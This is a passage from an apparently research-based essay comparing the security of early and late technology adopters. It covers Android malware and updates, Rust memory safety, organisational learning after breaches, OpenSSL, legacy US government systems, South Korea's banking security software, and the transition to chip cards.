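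That comparison is a little unfair to phones, because professionals look after a company's computers. In *Measuring PUP Prevalence and PUP Distribution through Pay-Per-Install Services*, Kotzias, Bilge and Caballero studied 3.9 million Windows computers belonging to customers of the security company Symantec. They found nuisance programs on 54% of them over 19 months in 2013 and 2014. If computers acquired these programs at a steady rate, about 15% would have done so in any four months, compared with 11.1% of the Android devices in 2019. The real figure for computers was probably higher, because some owners install such programs repeatedly. Phones therefore seem to have done better than ordinary people's computers, though the five years between the studies make it uncertain by how much.

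Measured infection rates can depend more on how infection is defined than on the type of device. Truong, Lagerspetz and colleagues (2013), in *The Company You Keep*, looked for known malicious apps on 55,000 Android devices and found exact matches on fewer than 0.3%. When they counted any app signed with the same key as malware, the share rose to 34% with one of their lists of malware. Other estimates from about that time ranged from 0.0009% to 4.3%.

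Phones largely closed off one route that unwanted software had used on Windows, where companies paid the makers of free programs to bundle in other programs. Kotzias and colleagues traced over a quarter of unwanted software downloads on Windows to services that arranged such deals. On Android, similar deals accounted for at most 4% of unwanted installations.

The store's checks also appear to help. Of the apps people installed from Google Play, 0.6% were unwanted, compared with 3.2% from other app stores and 3.8% from web downloads. In its review of Android security in 2018, Google found that devices with apps from outside Google Play were affected by harmful apps eight times as often as other devices. Some of that difference may come from the kind of person who looks for apps elsewhere.

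But Google Play handles so many installations that two-thirds of the unwanted ones still came from it. A malicious program called Necro, which the study found on 680,000 devices, got into the store inside popular apps such as the document scanner CamScanner. CamScanner's developers blamed an advertising component from another company. Malwarebytes' *224 malicious apps removed from the Google Play Store* (2025) describes a more recent group of apps that passed the store's checks and were used for advertising fraud.

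### Updates that never arrived

Microsoft supplied patches for Windows XP from 2001 until 2014 and sent them directly to users, whatever brand of computer they owned. Android phones had no such arrangement. Thomas and colleagues collected data from 20,400 devices owned by volunteers and found that a device received an average of 1.26 updates a year. Between July 2011 and July 2015, an average of 87.7% of devices were exposed to at least one of 11 known critical flaws.

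This figure excludes devices that had received an update that might have contained the fix. It also counts exposed phones, most of which may never have been attacked. But the flaws could let an attacker do things the sandbox is supposed to prevent, so the main protection on most phones had a known weakness.

Android is built on Linux, so a fix may begin with Linux's developers and then go through Google, the phone maker and often the network operator. New Linux releases took an average of 137 days to appear in a version of Android. Thomas and colleagues found that phone makers were the main bottleneck after that. Once a new version had appeared on one phone of a given model, half the phones of that model had it within 30 days, so operators and owners evidently passed on and installed updates fairly quickly when the maker provided them. Across all models, a new version took 350 days to reach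 half the phones.

Makers alter Android to suit their own phones, so they have to adapt and test each fix for many models. According to Android Authority, makers also often need operators' approval in some regions, and many promise updates for cheaper models only every two or three months. They also have little to gain from hurrying. Thomas and colleagues describe a "market for lemons", in which the maker knows whether a phone will get updates but the buyer can't tell, so a maker that spends money on updates can't easily charge more for them. Google did better with its own Nexus phones, which scored 5.17 out of 10 on a measure of how well makers kept phones updated, compared with 2.70 for other Android phones.

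Google issued Android patches every month from August 2015 until July 2025, when it issued none, according to SecurityWeek's *July 2025 Breaks a Decade of Monthly Android Patches* (2025). Google has since moved to a schedule based on how risky each flaw is, which is meant to make patching easier for phone makers.

Many Android phones still get no security fixes. Arntz (2026), in *Google issues Android security updates*, explains that support for Android 13 ended in March and that Google's October 2026 fixes covered only Android 14 and later. Yet 43.6% of active devices ran Android 13 or older that month, and only 1% ran the latest version, according to Sharma (2026), in *Android 17 is barely making a dent*. A study of 2,470 patched flaws, *Hey Google, What Exactly Do Your Security Patches Tell Us?* (2019), concluded that old versions probably share many of the flaws that Google fixes in newer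 ones.

Even owners of Google's newest phones can wait months for security fixes. *Aftershock* (Shehada and Qian, 2026) found that fixes for serious Linux flaws took a median of 181 days to reach the Pixel 9 and Pixel 10. This figure comes from only eight cases and leaves out fixes that had not arrived when the study ended, so the typical wait may be longer.

### Android's memory-safety flaws

Android has done much better at reducing memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or change memory that it shouldn't touch, as in the example of the overlong file name. Another common kind occurs when a program keeps using memory after releasing it for another purpose. Attackers can often use such mistakes to take control of a device.

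The programming languages C and C++ leave it to programmers to avoid these mistakes. Rust, a newer language, automates most of that work. Its compiler, which turns code into a working program, rejects code that might use memory after giving it up. The finished program also checks for attempts to go outside the bounds of a block of memory, and stops before they can damage anything.

According to Google, memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that in 2025 they fell below 20% for the first time. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, to about 36 in 2024, so their share did not shrink only because other kinds of flaw became more common.

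Google achieved this without rewriting Android. From about 2019, its developers wrote more and more of the new code in Rust and other memory-safe languages. People gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, so the total fell once new code stopped adding as many. Most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages in 2024. Google says its work to make this older code safer may also have helped.

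Vander Stoep estimates that Rust code has less than a thousandth as many memory-safety flaws per line as Android's C and C++ code. Google had found one such flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, which it fixed before release, compared with a historical rate of about 1,000 per million lines of C and C++. People have had less time to find flaws in the Rust code, which biases the comparison in its favour. But even if those 5 million lines contained nine more flaws, Rust would have 2 per million, 1/500 of the rate for C and C++.

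This can hardly be called learning by using. By 2019, Android had been in use for more than ten years, and three-quarters of its vulnerabilities were still memory-safety flaws. In that time, the software industry had tried fixing flaws as people reported them, making them harder to exploit, and searching for them with automated tools. Google says these methods all helped but didn't deal with the cause, because programmers kept adding new flaws.

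Google learned from experience what to change. Its records showed how common and dangerous memory-safety flaws were, and later that most of them were in recently written code, so leaving the old code alone was a reasonable risk. But Google still had to decide to switch languages, and it needed a suitable language to switch to. Android's designers knew about these flaws in 2008 and had people write apps in Java, which prevents most of them. However, Java was unsuitable for the lowest layers of the system, and the first stable version of Rust appeared only in 2015. Rust came largely from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, so Android's improvement depended on another developer's work.

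Practice may also have helped, to a lesser extent, once the change was under way. Reviews of Rust code became noticeably faster between 2023 and 2024, and Vander Stoep suspects this was because the Android team had become more expert in the language.

### Early and late buyers

Someone who bought an Android phone in 2011 got little from these improvements unless they replaced it. Thomas and colleagues saw the HTC Desire HD receive one update, at the beginning of 2012, and no more for the rest of the study. Someone who bought their first smartphone in 2020 started with a stronger sandbox, stricter rules on installing apps, and a store that was better at detecting malware.

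Early buyers could also get all of this by buying a new phone, and many did so about every two years. But restoring a backup onto the new phone copies any unwanted apps along with the rest, and such restorations accounted for 4.8% of the unwanted installations in 2019.

Late buyers didn't always get the newest technology either. In February 2015, phones in Rwanda tended to run older versions of Android than those of Thomas and colleagues' volunteers, while phones at a large multinational company ran newer ones. In the same study, phones on three Bangladeshi networks scored between 0.5 and 0.9 out of 10 for updates, compared with 3.9 for phones on O2 in Britain. The low scores may be due to customers buying cheaper phones from makers that rarely issued updates, rather than anything the networks did. The researchers never saw the Symphony W68, a cheap model, change version. An early adopter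 who bought a Galaxy Nexus was much better off than a late adopter who bought a W68.

These are comparisons between phones. To find out whether early or late adopters were safer, researchers would have to record when each person first bought a smartphone and compare people who spent similar amounts on their current phone.

### Mobile money

In parts of Africa, many people went from cash to paying by phone without ever having a bank card or a home computer. M-Pesa, which the operator Safaricom launched in Kenya in 2007, lets customers send money from a basic phone by entering a PIN. People who went straight from cash to phones had no card for a thief to copy and no computer for malware to infect, and a basic phone can't run malicious smartphone apps.

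But a mobile-money account is tied to a phone number, which the operator can move to another SIM card. In a SIM swap, a criminal tricks or bribes the operator's staff into moving the victim's number to the criminal's own card. The victim's phone loses its connection, and the criminal receives the victim's calls and security codes. To empty a mobile-money account, the criminal usually needs the PIN as well. They may get it by ringing the victim and pretending to be from the operator, much as callers trick Estonians into giving up the PINs for their digital identity. Sandboxes, signed apps and prompt updates don't prevent a SIM swap, because the criminal doesn't need access to the victim's phone.

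Customers who move on to banking apps face malware as well. Nokia's *Banking malware threats surging as mobile banking increases* (2021) reports that the number of new banking trojans, malicious programs that steal bank logins, rose by 80% in a year. They mainly targeted Android, and many also tried to steal the codes that banks send by text message. Nokia saw much of this activity in Europe and Latin America and linked it to the growing popularity of mobile banking. The 80% figure counts new programs and doesn't measure how many people lost money.

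Because they adopted digital payments late, mobile-money customers avoided some of the fraud that card and home-computer users faced, but they may not have lost less money overall. Malware counts can't settle this, because they miss fraud such as SIM swaps, which involves no malware. A better test would compare customer losses per $1,000 sent in countries that went straight to mobile money with those in countries that already had cards and online banking.

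## What do organisations learn from a breach?

Someone who loses a mobile-money account to a caller posing as the operator will probably be harder to fool next time. Learning by deploying depends on organisations also becoming better protected after a bad experience. Researchers can find out fairly easily what an organisation buys and whom it tries to hire after a breach, but it is much harder to find out whether the next attack fails.

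### What attacked organisations change

*The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios* (Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues, 2026) studied 102 American organisations that publicly disclosed a ransomware attack in 2019 or 2020. It paired each with an organisation of similar size, in the same narrow industry, that had not disclosed such an attack. It used a commercial database to see which security products each organisation had in 2018 and 2022.

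They sorted the products by five functions from a framework by NIST, the US standards agency: identifying what needs protection, protecting it, detecting attacks, responding to them and recovering afterwards. An organisation with three firewalls and nothing else covers only one function.

| Average per organisation | Attacked, 2018 to 2022 | Not attacked, 2018 to 2022 | Extra gain after an attack |
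|---|---|---|---|
| Functions covered, out of five | 1.54 to 2.42 | 1.51 to 1.93 | 0.47 |
| Core kinds of product, out of four | 1.31 to 1.91 | 1.41 to 1.37 | 0.64 |
| Total products | 2.43 to 6.51 | 2.46 to 5.11 | 1.51 (not significant) |

Both groups added protection, but the attacked organisations widened theirs more, by an extra 0.47 of a function on average. That is about one more function covered for every two attacked organisations than we would otherwise expect. The difference in total products is too uncertain to interpret, since it is compatible with both no extra products and three.

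Hajizada and colleagues had only one year of data from before the attacks, so they could not check whether the two groups had been changing in parallel. Some of the comparison organisations may also have hidden an attack, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Even in 2022, the average attacked organisation covered fewer than half of the five functions.

More importantly, the study counts installed products and doesn't measure later breaches. An alarm system that nobody watches counts the same as one monitored by a trained team. *Where is IT in Information Security?*, a study of 260 listed American firms over eight years, concluded that security spending may not prevent breaches unless the firm also becomes more aware of threats.

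Organisations also look for new staff. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues, in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, compared firms' job advertisements before and after a breach. Firms became two percentage points more likely to advertise a cybersecurity job, and the effect was strongest three months after they announced the breach. Losing paper records did not have this effect, which suggests that firms were reacting to the digital breach and not just to bad publicity.

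But job advertisements for lawyers and public relations staff rose by about the same amount. Bana and colleagues call this hiring "symbolic" because it deals with the aftermath of a breach rather than its cause. Heavy press coverage and online attention shifted firms towards hiring security staff, but most breaches attract little of either.

Firms may also have little financial reason to do more. RAND's *Cost of Cyber Incidents Not Large Compared with Other Business Losses* (2016) put the typical cost of an incident at 0.4% of a firm's revenue, compared with perhaps 5% lost to fraud. Sasha Romanosky, who led the research, suggested that firms might already be spending the right amount on security. That may be true for the firms, but their costs don't include most of the harm to the people whose data they lost.

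### Is a breach a better teacher than planning?

Security researchers disagree about whether organisations should wait to see how attackers behave. Threats keep changing, so an organisation that plans ahead may spend heavily on defences against attacks that never come. *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security* (Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2009) makes the mathematical case for reacting, using a game in which the attacker knows the defender's whole strategy. A defender who adjusts to past attacks can still do nearly as well as one who started with the best fixed plan, without knowing what the attacker wants.

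This works only if the defender learns from the whole history of attacks. A company that responds to a stolen laptop by spending its entire security budget on protecting laptops would do badly. The defender also has to notice the attacks, which Microsoft failed to do when intruders were reading its customers' email in 2023.

In Kwon and Johnson's 2014 study of 2,386 American hospitals over five years, security investments made before a breach were associated with fewer later failures than investments made in response to one. They were also more cost-effective, as Johnson explains in Vanderbilt University's *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?* Voluntary investments did more good than those made under outside pressure, which may help explain why hospitals' defences against hackers stopped improving soon after certification.

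The comparison may make reactive spending look less effective than it is, though, because hospitals that invest after a breach may have been weaker or more tempting targets from the start.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues ran into a similar problem in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, which uses a survey of 993 Israeli firms. The survey covered six basic precautions: strong passwords, prompt updates, two-factor login, antivirus software, encryption, and using only software that its maker still supports. Firms with all six were about 10 percentage points more likely to have dealt with an incident in the previous year, after allowing for size and industry. Many had presumably adopted the precautions after an incident.

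To get round this, Gandal and colleagues used an instrumental variable, as Li and colleagues did for cloud storage. Firms that fully implemented the Israeli government's 2017 security guidance probably had their precautions in place before the year in question. On this basis, adopting all six precautions cut the chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the firms most at risk, which were large, high-revenue firms that sold online and used the cloud.

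The margin of error is wide, running from a slight increase in risk to a fall of about 80 points. "Incidents" here include attempted attacks that security staff had to handle. Firms that followed the guidance may also have been more careful in other ways, such as training their staff, and that could explain some of the effect attributed to the precautions. Gandal and colleagues think their estimate is more likely to be too low, because some firms probably followed the guidance only after an incident.

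An organisation can learn about all six precautions without suffering a breach. All the firms in the study knew about the government's guidance, yet only 37% had all six in place. If this is typical, a breach mainly gives an organisation a reason to do what it already knew it should.

### OpenSSL after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is free software that encrypts connections between websites and their visitors. On 7 April 2014 the public learned of Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers read passwords and private keys from a server's memory. The flaw exposed an estimated 24% to 55% of popular encrypted websites.

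By the time of Heartbleed, OpenSSL had been in use for more than fifteen years, on a huge number of machines. But Walden (2020), in *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project*, found that it had no full-time developers, about $2,000 a year in donations and almost 1,500 unresolved issues. In 2006, its developers had started fixing bugs found by an automated code scanner, but records of such fixes stop in January 2009 and resume a month after Heartbleed.

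The Linux Foundation set up a fund that paid for two full-time developers and an audit of the code, and donations paid for two more developers. From July 2014, a core member of the team had to approve every change. In early 2015 the developers began a clean-up that removed about a tenth of the code, including support for old and insecure encryption methods. They also increased the number of automated tests from 42 in the version current at the time of Heartbleed to 152 in the version current in 2019.

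People found 91 vulnerabilities in OpenSSL between 2014 and 2016, or about 30 a year, compared with four a year before 2014. Only five of the 91 were in code written after Heartbleed, so the higher count was a sign that OpenSSL was getting safer.

From 2017 to 2019, the count fell to about seven a year, the same as in the four years before Heartbleed. But developers and outside researchers were searching the code much harder by then, and the flaws they found were less severe on average.

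OpenSSL's recovery is a good but unusual example of an organisation learning deeply from a failure. Heartbleed was a worldwide scandal, and the companies that depended on OpenSSL had the money and a reason to repair it. A small firm that loses its customer records can rarely expect outsiders to pay for new staff.

### Google after Aurora

In 2009 and early 2010, intruders broke into Google and other companies in Operation Aurora. Google responded by changing how its employees logged in. A password is a secret that the employee and the company share, so a fake login page can capture it. A hardware key is a small device that proves it is present without revealing its secret. The proof works only on the real site, so an employee who falls for a fake page gives the attacker nothing useful.

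According to *The day after the zero-days* (Provos, 2026), Google began introducing security keys around 2010 and has reported no successful theft of an employee's login by phishing since. This is Google's own account, and it can cover only thefts the company detected. Still, phishing is so common that a record close to this would be hard to achieve just by training employees to spot fake pages, and Google did not need them to get better at it.

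Google's lesson was public and fairly simple, but most large organisations still rely on passwords or other shared secrets more than fifteen years later. Provos blames old systems that assume a password is enough, since replacing passwords would disrupt every connection between those systems. Until recently, engineers who could do this work were also scarce, and a few large technology companies hired most of them.

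### What accidents teach airlines and rocket makers

Aviation and spaceflight have longer and better records of failure than computer security. Madsen and Desai studied more than 4,600 orbital launches between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. Organisations that had failed were less likely to fail later, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*. They also kept 89% of what they learned from a failure for at least a year, but only 34% of what they learned from a success.

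These figures may be partly or wholly an artefact. Researchers usually measure such learning by estimating how an organisation's risk of failure depends on its past successes and failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) showed that this method finds learning even in random numbers.

Suppose a weighted coin decides whether each launch succeeds, so the risk of failure never changes. Every run of successes ends in a failure, so within each run the failure comes when the count of past successes is highest. This makes successes appear to raise the risk. Because the overall risk doesn't rise, the method has to offset this by estimating that each past failure lowers the risk. The results would look like evidence of learning from failure and complacency after success.

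Bennett and Snyder applied the method to liver transplants in the United States and found apparent learning, but only about half as much as in random data. They then checked whether a death within a day of one transplant made such a death less likely at the same centre's next transplant. If anything, it became slightly more likely. They don't claim to have disproved the launch study, whose details differ from their simulations, but the 89% figure deserves little weight.

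Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, examined 1,346 accidents and lesser incidents at 310 American airlines from 1983 to 1997. They found that airlines whose past errors had more varied causes went on to have fewer accidents. Bennett and Snyder also list this study among those using a similar method. But it counted only errors from the previous three years, much as they recommend, and its main finding concerns the variety of errors and not just their number.

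One airline had two accidents within a year. In the first, a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane. In the second, mechanics forgot to replace covers on the engines, which then lost their oil in flight. Because the accidents were so different, the airline looked for something they had in common instead of blaming the pilot and the mechanics. It found that its emphasis on leaving on time had encouraged everyone to rush.

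Companies that suffer a breach often look for someone to blame. *Learning from Digital Failures?* (Say and Vasudeva, 2020) studied 8,760 listed American firms from 2005 to 2016 and, unlike most such research, tracked whether breached firms were breached again. Breached firms were more likely to replace their chief technology officer, but this had no significant effect on later breaches. They were also more likely to sell subsidiaries in unrelated businesses, and those that did had fewer breaches afterwards.

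Say and Vasudeva think the sales helped because the remaining businesses could share the same systems and security routines. A simpler explanation is that the firm had less left to attack. If so, the firm reduced its exposure without necessarily learning to protect what it kept.

Organisations seem to learn less from near misses than from disasters. In 2002 the space shuttle Atlantis lost a piece of foam insulation during launch, but the mission succeeded and NASA investigated only briefly. The next year the same fault destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven, and the investigators produced a 4,000-page report. A company that finds an intruder before any data is stolen may likewise have a valuable warning but little pressure to act on it.

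Organisations can also learn from each other's failures, though some learn more than others. Haunschild and Sullivan found that specialist airlines learned mainly from the variety in their own errors. Generalist airlines, which are more complex organisations, learned more from other airlines' experience and from general improvements in technology. An airline may still fail to act on a shared lesson. In 1995, British Airways recommended changes to Concorde's water deflector, but Air France had not made them when one of its Concordes crashed in 2000.

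Airlines have information to learn from because a public agency investigates their accidents and publishes the causes. By contrast, the US Air Force restricted access to its investigations of space launch failures into the 1990s, even for unclassified missions, according to The Space Review.

Accounts of computer breaches are often incomplete too. Kabanov and Madnick (2021), in *Applying the Lessons from the Equifax Cybersecurity Incident*, note that the legal settlement over the breach at Equifax, a credit-reporting company, set out what the company had to pay and repair but did not focus on why its defences had failed. Another company could read the settlement closely and still not know which of its own security practices to change.

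## Do early adopters keep their lead, or do late adopters inherit the lessons?

An organisation can benefit from another's breach without knowing about it, because if the supplier fixes its product in response, later customers get the safer version. Amazon changed its credential service after the theft from Capital One, and people who bought their first smartphone in 2020 started with safer defaults than people who bought one in 2011. In the worked example of two groups of 100 organisations, improvements like these let the late group start with half the early group's breach rate.

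Late adopters also inherit lessons through standards. A bank that goes online today can rely on TLS, the encryption protocol that every browser supports. Researchers have studied TLS and its predecessor, SSL, for decades, and developers generally fix flaws in it quickly. The bank's engineers don't need to know which past mistakes shaped the protocol.

Early adopters could use most of these improvements too, but lock-in may stop them. As an invented example, suppose breaches cost an early adopter $2 million in an average year with its old system and would cost $500,000 with a modern one. Any new system costs $10 million. A latecomer has to buy a system anyway, so it buys the modern one. The early adopter would spend $10 million to save $1.5 million a year, and would take almost seven years to recover the money. It may sensibly keep the old system and end up less secure than the latecomer.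 If most of the harm falls on customers, it has even less reason to switch.

Early adopters also have advantages that are hard to copy, such as tacit skill, which people can't fully write down. An analyst who has watched a hospital's network for ten years may know that a burst of traffic at 3 a.m. is the nightly backup, but that the same burst at noon is worrying. A newly connected hospital can buy the same monitoring software, but its staff still have to learn what is normal on their own network.

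Latecomers may also lack the money or staff to act on public lessons. Google's switch to hardware keys is public knowledge, but most large organisations have not done the same. Other protections depend on institutions that latecomers don't get by buying the technology, such as a national system for collecting fraud reports.

### Old systems in the US government

In June 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management, which keeps records on federal employees, announced that intruders had taken sensitive information on more than 22 million people. Some of it reportedly dated from 1985. The agency's 30-year-old personnel system was written in COBOL, a language from 1959, and a congressional investigation found that the system was too obsolete to encrypt the data.

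Some people nonetheless consider such legacy systems safer than new ones, an argument called "security by antiquity". Many old systems have few outside connections and little surviving documentation, so an attacker would struggle to learn how they work. Darrell Issa, then a member of Congress, reportedly said that "most hackers are not even old enough to understand the language".

Pang and Tanriverdi (2017), in *Security Breaches in the U.S. Federal Government*, examine this argument with an economic model of crime. An attack is worthwhile only if

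G ≥ C + pF

where G is the attacker's expected gain, C is the cost of the attack, p is the chance of getting caught and F is the punishment. Obscurity raises C. But an old system may hold decades of valuable records, which raises G. It is also hard to patch, and agencies often connect it to other systems through converters that an attacker can exploit, which lowers C. Obscurity probably protects less than it did in 2017, too, because AI tools can now find decades-old flaws in hours, as they did in the EPICS control system. An attacker would still have to get hold of the agency's code.

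To find out which effect was stronger, Pang and Tanriverdi used the incidents that 24 federal agencies reported from 2012 to 2015. They had no list of old systems, so they calculated the share of each agency's IT spending over the previous five years that went to developing or modernising systems rather than running existing ones. This share averaged about 23% and ranged from 5% to 55%. They compared each agency with itself over time, so permanent differences between agencies, such as NASA and the Department of Justice, can't explain the results.

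The table shows how incidents changed with each extra percentage point of the IT budget that an agency spent on modernisation or on cloud services.

| Kind of incident | Modernisation | Cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| All incidents | 5% fewer | No significant link |
| Phishing and similar tricks | 9% fewer | 1.1% fewer |
| Malicious software | 6% fewer | 1.2% fewer |
| Mishandled electronic data | 7% fewer | 1.5% fewer |
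| Lost or stolen equipment | No significant link | 1.1% fewer |
| Mishandled paper records | 7% fewer | 0.6% more |

These results contradict security by antiquity, but the effect of modernisation looks suspiciously large. If it compounds, an agency that spent ten points more would have about 40% fewer incidents. The link between modernisation and fewer mishandled paper records is also odd, because a new computer system should do little to stop the mishandling of printouts. Perhaps the modernised agencies printed less, or perhaps some agencies got better managers, who both replaced old systems and made staff more careful. In that case, the study's estimate of the effect of modernisation also includes the effect of good management.

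Pang and Tanriverdi also studied breaches of personal information from 2005 to 2016, using the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's public list. Modernisation was not linked to these breaches before 2011. After that, each extra point of modernisation was associated with about 1% fewer breaches. They suggest the change came from more sophisticated attacks. That would fit lock-in, since an old design does no harm until the threats change. But the timing is uncertain because these breaches were rare, at about one per agency every three years.

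Good governance seems to compensate for some of the risk of old systems. Each agency's inspector general, an independent auditor, scored its security practices out of 100, including how it trained staff and whether it closed the accounts of people who had left. In agencies with higher scores, old systems were less strongly linked to unauthorised access, lost equipment and denial-of-service attacks. But the scores made no significant difference to the link between old systems and incidents overall.

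*Strategic Roles of IT Modernization and Cloud Migration in Reducing Cybersecurity Risks* (2022), the published version of the study, found that each extra percentage point spent on modernisation was associated with 5.6% fewer incidents, and that moving old systems to the cloud was also associated with fewer incidents. The 2017 version found no significant link between cloud spending and total incidents, so the cloud result probably depends on the method of analysis. Pang and Tanriverdi attribute the cloud result partly to providers being able to fix a flaw for all their customers at once, and partly to providers paying security experts more than the government can.

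An incident in this data may also be trivial. In 2016 agencies no longer had to report incidents that had no effect on their operations, and the government's total fell from 77,183 to 30,899. The data don't show which system an attacker got into either, so the link between old systems and incidents is indirect.

The study also did not measure how early an agency had adopted computers. An agency that bought its first computer in 1960 and kept replacing its systems would count as modern. The study is therefore evidence that old systems are risky, but not that early adopters inevitably get stuck with them. In practice, many do get stuck. GAO, which audits the government for Congress, describes federal efforts to update old IT as years behind schedule.

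### South Korea's compulsory security software

South Korea was one of the first countries where most people had fast internet at home, and it adopted online banking just as quickly. *On the Security of Internet Banking in South Korea* (Kim, Huh and Anderson, 2011) traces the country's later security problems to a decision that made sense at the time.

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption. Browsers sold abroad could use keys of only 40 bits, later 56. There are about a trillion possible 40-bit keys, few enough for a determined attacker to try them all. In 1998 a Korean government agency developed its own encryption method, SEED, with 128-bit keys, of which there are 2⁸⁸ times as many. The government launched an internet banking system the next year, and 20 banks were using it by the end of 2000.

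No browser supported SEED, so customers had to install a plug-in, an extra program that works inside the browser. The banks built theirs with ActiveX, a Microsoft technology that let web pages run programs with access to the computer's files and devices. ActiveX worked only in Internet Explorer on Windows, and from 2002 the law required online banking and shopping to use certificates that relied on ActiveX. By then the original reason for the plug-ins was gone, because the United States had largely lifted its export limits in 2000.

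In 2005 a criminal used a keylogger, a program that records what someone types, to get a South Korean bank customer's password and steal money from the account. The government responded in 2006 by requiring banks to make customers install firewalls and software to block keyloggers. Prescribing particular products made the response hard to revise and added to the country's lock-in.

Kim and colleagues found that the compulsory products offered modest protection at best. The firewall ran only while the customer was banking, so malware could wait and send out stolen data afterwards. In a 2008 government survey, 98.2% of respondents kept the secret key for their digital signature on a hard disk or a device such as a USB stick, where malware could copy it. Lock-in also kept customers from banking with newer browsers such as Chrome, so they missed the better security that late adopters elsewhere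 got for free.

The government dropped the legal requirement in 2015, when Microsoft was also abandoning ActiveX. Most banks still required the software, and its makers found another way to connect it to web pages. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Yun, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version. Each program starts with the computer and runs constantly, waiting for requests from web pages. When a customer visits the bank's site, the page uses the program to do things that a browser's sandbox would forbid, such as reading a file. If the program doesn't respond, the site sends the customer to an installation page.

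A malicious website may be able to make the same requests. Yun and colleagues found 19 vulnerabilities in these programs, some of which let an attacker take over the computer. Attackers could also steal what someone typed through software designed to block keyloggers, because it intercepted every keystroke to encrypt it. The makers have fixed these flaws, but the design still conflicts with the security rules of modern browsers.

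Fixes also reach customers slowly. Yun and colleagues checked the computers of 48 volunteers and found an average of nine such programs on each. More than half had versions from 2022 or earlier. Most of the volunteers were in their twenties and had answered advertisements from the researchers' institution or on social networks, so they may not be typical. A separate survey covered 400 people, matched to the population by age and sex. Of those who used online banking, 97% had installed the software, and 59% of all respondents didn't understand what it did.

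The makers have also failed to benefit from other developers' work. Palant (2023) found in *South Korea's online security dead end* that they were building their programs with tools about 15 years old. One program contained a free software library more than a decade out of date. The program's maker had adopted none of the more than 50 versions released since, which included many security fixes.

North Korean hackers have exploited the software in real attacks. One program they used, Inisafe, was installed on more than 10 million computers, according to a South Korean intelligence service estimate reported in The Asia Business Daily's *Software Breached by North Korean Hacking* (2023). The hackers broke into far fewer computers than that. Yun and colleagues cite a police finding that 61 institutions were affected.

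In September 2025 South Korea's National Security Office said it planned to restrict software that banks and public bodies force on users, The Asia Business Daily reported. But in October 2026, 9 of the country's 19 banks still required it, according to parliamentary figures cited in *"Bank security programs are a route for hackers"* (Im, 2026). At a bank that hackers had recently broken into, inspectors had found 22 flaws in servers connected with one of the programs. Nobody has established that the hackers used those flaws.

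After an attack disrupted banks and broadcasters in 2013, Korean regulators required financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from the internet. *Fighting AI with AI* (Park, 2026) reports that the authorities now plan to phase out this protection too, in favour of defences that use AI. Experts warn that removing the rule before the replacement is ready could create new vulnerabilities. But banks have little time to make the change. *Banks ramp up cybersecurity budgets for 2027 following hacking spree* (Lee, 2026) reports that recent attacks, possibly carried out with the help of AI, affected about 25,000 customers of Shinhan Bank alone.

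South Korea's experience is good evidence of lock-in, but early adoption was only part of the cause. The British and American banks in Kim and colleagues' comparison used the encryption in ordinary browsers and had no old plug-ins to remove. South Korea became locked in because the law specified how banks should protect customers, and banks then built their services around those methods. Estonia also built a national system early, but its identity cards contained alternative cryptographic software, so the country could switch when the first kind failed. These studies don't compare Korean customers' financial losses with those elsewhere, so they can't show that South Korea's banking was less safe overall.

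### Chip cards and the cost of being late

Payment cards seem to be a counterexample, because the country that waited longest to adopt chip cards had the worst fraud. The magnetic stripe on an older card holds the same data for every purchase, so a thief who copies it can make a working counterfeit. A chip card uses a secret key to produce a different code for each purchase. The key never leaves the chip, and a copied code can't be reused.

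*The EMV Chip Card Transition* (Congressional Research Service, 2016) reports that 80 countries had 1.62 billion chip cards by late 2012, and that the United States was the last major country to adopt them. European countries had switched years earlier. Richard Oliver of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta warned that criminals would "continue to migrate to the United States", according to Finextra's *US risks becoming a global centre for card fraud*. America's delay also weakened protection for Europeans. Their cards usually kept a magnetic stripe for use abroad, so a criminal could copy the stripe in Paris and use a counterfeit card in New York.

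American banks and shops had little reason to switch to chip cards on their own, because a chip was of little use unless the shop also had a chip reader. The card networks gave both a reason to switch by changing who paid for fraud. The Congressional Research Service explains that if someone used a counterfeit card after 1 October 2015, the loss would fall on whichever party had not switched to chips. A shop that still relied on the magnetic stripe could therefore have to pay for fraud committed with a fake copy of a chip card.

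The share of in-person US credit card payments that used chip technology in both the card and the terminal rose from under 5% in 2015 to nearly 90% in 2022, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City. But *Payment Card Fraud Rates in the United States Relative to Other Countries* (Hayashi, 2019) found that the US in-person fraud rate was still significantly higher than elsewhere after the move to chips. This fits Oliver's warning, but it doesn't prove that criminals had moved to the United States from Europe.

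Hayashi (2025), in *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States After the Migration*, examined a large class of debit card payments, those on networks that approve and settle purchases in separate steps. Counterfeit fraud on these payments did not decline, and fraud with lost or stolen cards increased. Banks lost less, but shops and cardholders lost more. The new liability rule shifted some of the losses without reducing fraud.

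One likely reason is that most American banks introduced the chip without requiring a PIN. A chip makes a card hard to copy but doesn't stop a thief from using the original. Many European countries had already introduced the two together. Adopting late let the United States copy a tested standard, but its banks and shops still had to choose the safer version and pay for it.

Early adopters had a harder time than this comparison suggests. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City reports that in many countries fraud on online and phone purchases rose significantly right after the move to chips, because a criminal needs only the card's details for those purchases. *The U.S. Adoption of Computer-Chip Payment Cards* (Sullivan 2013) describes mixed results in France, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The United Kingdom eventually controlled the new kinds of fraud, partly because it had a system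 for collecting fraud data and tracking changes. The United States had no such system, and American banks could not get one by buying British chip technology.

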